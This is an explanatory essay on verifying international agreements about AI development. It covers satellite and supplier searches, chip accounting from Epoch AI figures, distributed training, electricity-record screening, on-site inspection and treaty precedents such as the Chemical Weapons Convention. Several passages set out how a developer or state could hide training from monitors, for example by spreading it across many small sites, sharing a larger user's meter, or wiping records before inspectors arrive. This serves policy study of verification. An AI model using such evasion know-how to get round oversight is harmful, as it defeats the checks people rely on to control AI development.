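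A large site needs technicians, any of whom might reveal its existence, and it also needs suppliers. Data centres contain many specialised components besides chips, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using suppliers' records to look for hidden sites. Wasil and colleagues propose searching customs records for the same reason. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also suggests combining satellite images with inspections of suspect buildings.

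### Counting chips instead of buildings

A separate check is to count the AI chips that exist and find out who has them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced ones, and only three firms make the fast memory they need, so a few companies hold most of the records. If factories have shipped a million chips and the buyers can account for only 900,000, the other 100,000 still need to be found, even if satellite images show nothing suspicious.

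Koopmanschap and Barten take their figures from Epoch AI. Of about 20.2 million chips produced, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Another 1.12 million went to Chinese customers and 3.36 million to other owners. The data centres in Epoch AI's catalogue housed about 3 million chips, or roughly 15 per cent of the total.

The figures appear to be in H100-equivalents, although Koopmanschap and Barten call these units chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts the Chinese share of the world's AI computing power at just over 5 per cent, which matches 1.12 million out of 20.2 million.

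The figures are also about a year old. The ownership data end in December 2025, and the 15 per cent figure dates from November 2025. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* that capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that growth continued, total capacity was about 60 million H100-equivalents by late November 2026.

At that point the catalogue covered 96 sites with 15.1 gigawatts of IT power, according to Epoch AI. Four of the largest sites need 0.8 to 1.3 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. If the others are similar, the catalogue covered about 12 to 19 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 20 to 30 per cent of the total.

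A chip that has not been traced to a specific owner is not necessarily hidden. Epoch AI's "other" category includes smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, projects backed by governments outside the United States, companies that train their own models, and scientific laboratories. CoreWeave alone has 850 megawatts of active data centres. Epoch AI knows of these owners but lacks the figures to say how many chips each has. It also groups Chinese customers together because it has not yet worked out how many chips each one bought.

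Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running, assuming that installation takes three months. The roughly 4 million awaiting installation were almost as many as the 4.5 million with no named owner.

Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. Five American companies held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, but most of the capacity that Epoch AI had traced to owners was outside its catalogue of sites. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) adds estimates of how much computing leading AI developers use, which is separate from who owns the chips and where they are.

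Chip accounting is also too imprecise to reveal a single missing cluster. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives most of its estimates with an uncertainty of about 1.5 times in either direction. Errors for different chips partly cancel in the total, but an error of only 5 per cent in 20.2 million would still be about a million, ten times the size of a cluster of 100,000.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. But the limit rules out very little, because the largest known AI data centre by computing capacity, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

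Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, in breach of American export controls, with a central estimate of 660,000. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is discovered, and the report allows for anything from 10 to 80 per cent.

Epoch AI cites the case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that had reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, but nobody has proved that the rest went to China. Smuggled chips may also end up in ordinary data centres, since selling them is legal inside China.

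A second count can test the first if it uses different evidence. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares a supply-based estimate of China's computing, about 2.7 million H100-equivalents including foreign cloud services, with an estimate of what its AI industry needs, about 2.8 million. The second estimate involves a lot of guesswork, as its author admits, so the close match is weaker confirmation than it seems.

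Counting chips would become much more reliable if an agreement required companies to track every new chip from the factory to a monitored building. Inspectors would then only have to find the chips that were already hidden when the agreement began.

### Training spread over many sites

Detection by size works only if a large project needs a large building. In conventional training, all the chips work on the same version of the model and share their results after each small batch of data. They exchange so much information so often that developers prefer to keep them in one place.

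In 2023 researchers published a different method called DiLoCo. Each group of chips has its own full copy of the model and trains it for many steps before exchanging updates with the others. Because the groups communicate much less often, they can be far apart. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 398*, describes later work by Google DeepMind that made distributed training use network capacity about 100 times more efficiently, further reducing the need for a single large data centre.

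A project using 100,000 H100-equivalents could, in principle, spread them over 100 sites of 1,000 each. It would still use at least 100 megawatts in total, but each site would draw about 1 megawatt and have the same kind of chillers as a hospital. A satellite search designed to find sites of 10 megawatts or more might miss all 100.

Splitting a project up also gives investigators more places to find it. If each of k sites has an independent chance q of discovery, the chance of discovering at least one is

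1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

If there are 100 sites and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of being found, the chance of finding at least one is about 63 per cent. If the chance for each site is practically zero, as it may be when satellites look for small sites, extra sites make almost no difference. They matter more for methods that can find a small site, such as checking electricity records or using an informant.

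Distributed training is also limited by memory, because each island needs enough to hold the whole model. Small islands can therefore train only small models. A developer can partly make up for this by training a small model for longer, but that takes more computing. Parshall estimates that a very large training run of 10²⁷ arithmetic operations would need about 1,300 islands of 16 chips if memory were unlimited. If each island had only 1,280 gigabytes, the maximum that one draft treaty allows without registration, the same run would need nearly 34,000 islands.

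### Looking for small sites in electricity records

Parshall considers whether electricity records could reveal a cluster of 16 H100 chips, the size above which a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would require owners to register. An eight-chip server is rated at 10.2 kilowatts but usually runs at about 80 per cent of that, so two servers use about 16 kilowatts. Cooling adds an estimated 60 per cent, bringing the total to about 26 kilowatts, compared with 1.2 kilowatts for an average American household.

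The screening uses two numbers. The first is average load, which is above 25 kilowatts at about 943,000 American commercial buildings, or 16 per cent of them. The second is the load factor,

average load ÷ peak load.

Chips that train around the clock have a load factor close to 1, while a typical business that closes at night has a load factor of about 0.5. An owner could switch the chips off at night to look more like a business, but would then need twice as many to finish training in the same time.

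Parshall looked for buildings averaging more than 50 kilowatts with a load factor above 0.9. Of 796 buildings with real measurements, 6 qualified, or about 0.8 per cent. In a computer model of the national building stock, about 8 out of 492,000 did. If the measured share applied to all 492,000, inspectors would have some 3,700 buildings to check instead of about 8, though the measured buildings are not a representative sample. Both counts exclude buildings averaging 25 to 50 kilowatts, the range that includes a single 16-chip island with its own meter.

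Utilities already find hidden loads of this size. By the early 2010s, illegal cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year. Parshall estimates that there were up to 4,000 sites using 20 to 40 kilowatts each. The utility, BC Hydro, compared the power entering parts of its network with the total on customers' meters and looked for the source of any difference, eventually cutting the theft by more than 80 per cent. This method would not reveal an AI developer who pays for its electricity, because the meters would account for the power, so an investigator would have to recognise the pattern of use.

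The pattern disappears if the island shares a meter with a much larger user. Parshall assumes that the host must use at least five times as much power as the island to avoid attracting attention, which leaves about 235,000 possible hosts for a 16-chip island. The only remaining option he considers is to inspect hosts at random. If k of N hosts contain an island, the number of inspections needed for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one is about

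N × (1 − 0.05^(1/k)).

Parshall allows two years for the search, because a slower training run would probably fall behind newer methods.

| Operations in the training run | 16-chip islands needed | Inspections a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 13 | 24,112 |
| 10²⁶ | 131 | 2,649 |
| 10²⁷ | 1,313 | 267 |

Larger projects are easier to detect because they need more islands. For comparison, OSHA, the American workplace-safety agency, carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. If islands can also be hidden inside very large hosts, Parshall's worst-case figures rise to about 40,000, 6,700 and 800.

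These numbers assume that inspectors always find the chips when they visit the right building. If they missed the chips on half of those visits, the number of visits needed would double. Finding one island would also not reveal where the others are.

The table also omits the smallest run that the draft treaty would prohibit, 10²⁴ operations. On Parshall's assumptions, two 16-chip islands could complete such a run in two years. By the same formula, inspectors would need to make about 91,000 visits a year, three times OSHA's total, to have a 95 per cent chance of finding one of the islands.

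Parshall also leaves out power generated off the grid. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* counts four data centres completed in 18 months with their own power supply, totalling 2 gigawatts. Satellite images show nearly 60 gas turbines at the two Colossus sites in Memphis, so a large private power plant is visible from above even if the utility has no record of its output. Equipment supplying 26 kilowatts would be much harder to notice.

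The method also depends on trustworthy electricity data. A government can reasonably assume it has such data when it is looking for a private company on its own territory, although privacy law may limit what it can collect. Sacramento's utility, for example, gave police lists of customers using more than 3.8 kilowatts on average, and a digital-rights group sued over the searches. If the government itself is hiding the chips, it may also control the utility, the meter readings and inspectors' access to the buildings.

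## What on-site inspection would add for AI computing

Inspectors inside a data centre can read the labels on the chips, look behind locked doors and question the staff. Studies of the value of such inspections include the survey of ten methods by Wasil and colleagues; *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart; *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and four colleagues; and *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Harack, Trager and colleagues. They broadly agree that inspectors could count chips with familiar methods, but that finding out what the chips have computed is much harder.

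### Counting chips and finding hidden rooms

Wasil and colleagues suggest giving every AI chip a unique identifier, which inspectors would compare with the operator's list. They would not have to read them all. If a fraction f of the listed chips is missing or swapped, checking n chips at random finds at least one discrepancy with probability

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 1 per cent of the chips are missing, 300 checks give a 95 per cent chance of noticing. If only 0.1 per cent are missing, the same chance requires about 3,000 checks. Between visits, cameras and seals could show whether anybody had moved the chips. The IAEA already uses numbered seals to reveal tampering with containers of nuclear material, but nobody has agreed on standards for using this method in data centres.

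Inspectors can look for a hidden room by measuring the building, comparing it with the plans, and following the cables and cooling pipes. They can also compare the electricity entering the site with the amount used by the equipment they have seen. If 100 megawatts enter and that equipment accounts for 95, the other 5 could run roughly 3,300 to 5,000 H100 chips elsewhere in the building. IAEA inspectors already check the layout of nuclear plants against their declared designs, and the same techniques would work in a data centre.

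A chip's location can also be checked without a visit. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a chip answers a server within 4 milliseconds, including the time for the signal to travel both ways, it must be within 400 kilometres of that server. The operator cannot speed up the answer, and delaying it only makes the chip seem farther away. The weak point is the secret key that the chip uses to prove its identity, because anyone who extracted it could make another machine answer instead. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes this method as "novel" and video inspection of data centres as "relatively established".

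### Checking what the chips are doing

An electricity meter shows how heavily a site is being used, and a more sensitive instrument might show what kind of computing is being done there. Chips that are training a model together usually alternate between calculating and exchanging results, so their power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes measurements of the current drawn by an Nvidia H200 chip while it trained models, ran them for users and did work unrelated to AI. Some of the recordings contain training hidden inside work declared as serving users, the kind of cheating that would worry an inspector. This was a laboratory experiment, whereas a data centre has thousands of chips and an operator who may try to disguise what they are doing. Scher and Thiergart expect that it would be difficult to classify work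 by its power use against a determined state, though perhaps feasible if inspectors can see the code for a time.

Scher and Thiergart think limiting the connections between groups of chips is more promising. A group of, say, 128 chips would have fast links inside it and a very slow link to everything else. If the slow link carried 10 megabytes a second, it could transmit more than two million words or word fragments a second, far more than the group needs to answer users. But each step of conventional training for a model with 100 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) produces about 200 gigabytes of updates, which would take more than five hours to send once over this link. Inspectors would need to examine the cables but not the code. The proposal would need only small changes to existing equipment, but training methods that communicate a hundred times less would cut those five hours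 to a few minutes.

The most ambitious check would compare the declared work with what the chips actually ran. A recording device would turn the data passing through the machines into short codes called cryptographic commitments. A commitment does not reveal the data, but it no longer matches if anyone later changes even one digit. Inspectors would choose pieces of work at random. The operator would supply the original data and programs to a separate, jointly secured data centre, which would check them against the codes, run the work again and compare the results.

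The formula for counting chips applies here too. If 1 per cent of the pieces are false, rerunning 300 of them gives a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one, provided that rerunning a false piece always exposes it. That is a large assumption, because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which they add them, so an honest rerun may not match exactly. An operator could also try to design false programs that pass. Baker and colleagues list both among the unsolved problems.

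The recording device could be in the AI chips, on each server, or on the data centre's link to the outside world. Some chips already have security features that could produce such records, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips would withstand attacks by a well-funded state. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording everything that crosses the outside link, which would avoid putting a device on every server. A training run that sent nothing out would leave little trace in that record, and somebody could carry the finished model out by hand to avoid recording its transfer.

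Even good records have to be nearly complete. A site with 100,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of their rated 8-bit speed performs about 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations a year. If inspectors can account for 99 per cent of the work, the remainder is 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations. Koopmanschap and Barten list four draft agreements whose limits on a single training run range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The unexplained 1 per cent would be enough for 25 runs at the lowest limit, or 2.5 per cent of one run at the highest.

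### How ready the methods are

| Study | Available now or fairly soon | Further off |
|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | Whistleblowers and customs data; inspectors with relevant expertise, once standards exist | Chips that report their own location or activity |
| Scher and Thiergart | Physical inspections at once; one kind of secure add-on processor in under two years | Most other methods, which need years of research |
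| Baker and colleagues | Whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence | Chip features, network taps and power sensors that a state could not easily evade |
| Harack and colleagues | Add-on recording devices, perhaps after several months of focused work | Verifying rules on data-centre computing, which is not possible today but likely after five years of serious effort |

These are researchers' judgements, since nobody has yet tried the methods against a state determined to cheat. Harack and colleagues deliberately made the problem hard by assuming that developers could spread training over many sites with little loss, and that an agreement might have to cover secret military uses. Their five years begin only when governments make a serious effort.

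*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable". It also cites an auditing scale by Miles Brundage and colleagues. The top level of that scale combines short-notice visits with destructive tests of sample chips and continuous monitoring for deception, and Brundage and colleagues consider it infeasible for now. The two ratings are compatible because inspectors could already count chips but could not yet prove that none of them had a secret function. According to Harack and colleagues, nobody can check the entire structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

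The studies disagree more about how far to rely on people as sources. Baker and colleagues think that whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence could each provide meaningful evidence of compliance and would need little preparation. Harack and colleagues consider people too unreliable for an agreement to depend on them alone. The nuclear cases support both views. A defector explained Iraq's calutrons, but Syria kept its reactor secret even from the army's chief of staff, so few people could have revealed it.

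### How far the comparison with uranium holds

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, argues that AI verification could become about as manageable as nuclear verification, given enough preparation. He reviewed agreements to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, limit American and Russian arsenals, and ban nuclear tests. For each type, the strongest widely used verification system had no known major failure, although weaker predecessors failed, notably in Iraq. This record is encouraging, but it would not include undiscovered violations.

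Baker also estimates that inspecting large AI data centres would cost about as much as nuclear inspections, or less. He points out that all the strongest nuclear systems grew out of weaker ones, and advises governments to start with a limited system for AI that they can extend later.

The comparison between nuclear and AI inspections is weakest on physical traces. Inspectors found uranium particles at Al Kibar nine months after the bombing, although Syria had cleared the site. A computation leaves files and heat, and the heat soon disperses. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes and fits on a pocket-sized drive. If the operator copies the model elsewhere and wipes the machines, inspectors who arrive a year later may find electricity bills showing that the chips were busy but no record of what they computed.

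Gaps in monitoring are therefore harder to repair for computing than for uranium. If inspectors regain access to Iran's enriched uranium, they can measure it again and compare the result with their last estimate. Continuity of knowledge still matters, because somebody may have moved or used some of the uranium in the meantime. But inspectors cannot go back and measure what a chip did, so if a month of records is missing, nobody may ever be able to account for that month's work.

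Programs also change much faster than nuclear plants. An operator can stop a training run and start answering users' questions within minutes, so what an inspector sees is poor evidence of what the chips were doing hours earlier. Small numbers of chips are easy to move too. An eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms, so two of them, holding 16 chips, would fit in a van. Moving 100,000 chips would require moving 12,500 servers with a total weight of about 1,600 tonnes, more than twenty times the weight of Syria's hidden uranium.

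In other respects, chips are easier to control than uranium. Many countries have uranium deposits, and Syria made its own reactor fuel, but very few companies can make advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines used to print the finest circuits. They consider a secret factory for leading chips infeasible today, but think one could become possible if less advanced chips become sufficient for dangerous AI.

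Natural uranium barely decays over a human lifetime, so the metal found in Syria in 2026 was still potentially useful to a weapons programme. Hidden chips lose value faster because they wear out and newer ones soon outperform them. Better algorithms partly offset this loss by letting old chips train more capable models, so inspectors could not just wait for a hidden cluster to become harmless.

### Whether inspection is necessary, and whether states would accept it

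An agreement that only limited the size of the largest data centres might not need inspectors, because satellite images can show large data centres and roughly how much power they use. Baker notes that the United States and the Soviet Union verified some arms agreements with satellites and, presumably, spies. Relying on satellites would also spare governments the political difficulty of admitting foreign inspectors. But a permitted data centre could train a forbidden model without breaking the size limit. Harack and colleagues conclude that no state can reliably see the details of a rival's computing from outside, even with spies and hackers.

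Rules on what the chips may do therefore require some form of access. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include on-site inspectors. The strict system they describe would put every AI chip in a monitored building, with inspectors, cameras, power and network measurements, and reruns of declared work. If doubts remained, the inspectors could have the chips switched off. This is the strongest part of their argument, because confirming that a chip has no power is much easier than establishing what it is computing. But switching chips off would be extremely expensive for the owner, and it would not affect chips that inspectors had never found.

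Scher and Thiergart argue that on-site access can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet. If governments wanted an agreement urgently, they could send people to count chips and install cameras while engineers developed better tools.

The main objection to inspection is that it would expose secrets. A stolen model gives the thief much of what its developer paid for, and the code and data in a military data centre may reveal what the armed forces are planning. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that states may see inspections as intrusive, and Baker and colleagues warn that careless verification could also hinder innovation and concentrate power. A state that was obeying every rule might still reasonably refuse to let a rival's experts near its machines.

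Some supporters of inspection answer with precedent. Baker notes that the United States and the Soviet Union disclosed the locations of their nuclear bases and admitted each other's inspectors. Others give a technical answer. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could make AI rules credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies. In the scheme that he and his colleagues described in 2025, sensitive data would go only to a neutral data centre that both sides had helped to build and secure. Inspectors would learn whether the computing work had passed a test without seeing the work itself.

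The missile inspection precedent is a good argument for counting chips, because a count reveals little about what the chips are used for. It is a weaker argument for examining code, because inspectors who counted the warheads on a missile could not copy the missile, as they might copy code. That objection remains strong until somebody builds the neutral data centre and shows that it can resist both sides' best hackers. In the meantime, Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI computing away from other sensitive equipment, such as advanced military hardware, so that governments have fewer reasons to keep inspectors out later.

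### What rights inspectors would need

Syria delayed the IAEA's first visit to Al Kibar and then did not let inspectors return for eighteen years. To prevent this, an AI agreement would have to give inspectors access at short notice, including to undeclared sites. It would also need rules for protecting secrets, so that a state could not use secrecy as an excuse to refuse inspection, and consequences for states that refused anyway.

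The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, provides for inspections of this kind. Any member can request a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, declared or not, and the inspected state has no right to refuse. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the inspections, must give the state at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country. The OPCW's executive council can stop an inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours of receiving the request. An IAEA special inspection, by contrast, goes ahead only if the state lets the inspectors in.

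The convention protects secrets through "managed access". The inspected state can cover equipment, log off computers and restrict inspectors to randomly chosen rooms. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying. A data centre would need different rules, because inspectors would be there to examine the computers that managed access lets the state log off.

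The timetable would also need to change. The inspected state may take up to 108 hours after the team's arrival to let it inside the perimeter, although inspectors can start monitoring vehicles leaving the site much earlier. With the 12 hours' notice, the state has up to five days. To empty a site of 100,000 chips in that time, workers would have to remove more than 100 servers an hour, which satellites or the inspectors at the exits would probably detect. But an operator could remove two servers before the team landed, or delete a program in seconds. Short notice would therefore help mainly with large sites, unless sealed instruments had been recording before the visit.

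In the convention's first 25 years, no member requested a challenge inspection, even though governments publicly accused one another of violations. The threat of inspection may have deterred some cheating, but this can't be measured. Governments may also have been reluctant to request one. An inspection that finds nothing embarrasses the accuser, helps a guilty state that has hidden its weapons well, and may lead the accused state to request an inspection in return. IAEA staff had similar worries about requesting a special inspection in Syria. Six of the eight AI proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison include challenge inspections, so they rely on a power that states have been very slow to use.

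Routine visits avoid some of this difficulty because they involve no accusation. New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed each side to inspect the other's nuclear forces up to 18 times a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and had not resumed when Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. An agreement on AI could combine a fixed number of short-notice visits with challenge inspections for undeclared sites, but it would still depend on the governments continuing to cooperate.

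The hardest part of an inspection agreement to write may be the consequence for refusing an inspection. The IAEA's board reported Syria to the UN Security Council in 2011, but Syria still kept the inspectors out. The United States and China, the two leading powers in AI, can each veto any action by the Council. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could define refusal as a violation in itself and treat it as a sign of a more serious one. Other members could then respond without first proving what was in the building. They could, for example, stop supplying chips, though this would have little effect on a state that makes its own. If the agreement provided no response, rivals might threaten sabotage instead.

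### The position in December 2026

No international agreement gives inspectors the right to enter AI data centres, and there is no public sign that governments are negotiating one. The detailed drafts of such an agreement come from researchers and campaigners.

The most relevant official talks are between the United States and China. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue would let the two sides exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Neither the dialogue nor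 the channel gives either country access to the other's data centres.

At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Donald Trump opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi Jinping called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The next day, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). More than a week later, neither government had explained how this would work in practice (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Harack and colleagues expect verification to remain most limited for military uses, even after five years of serious effort.
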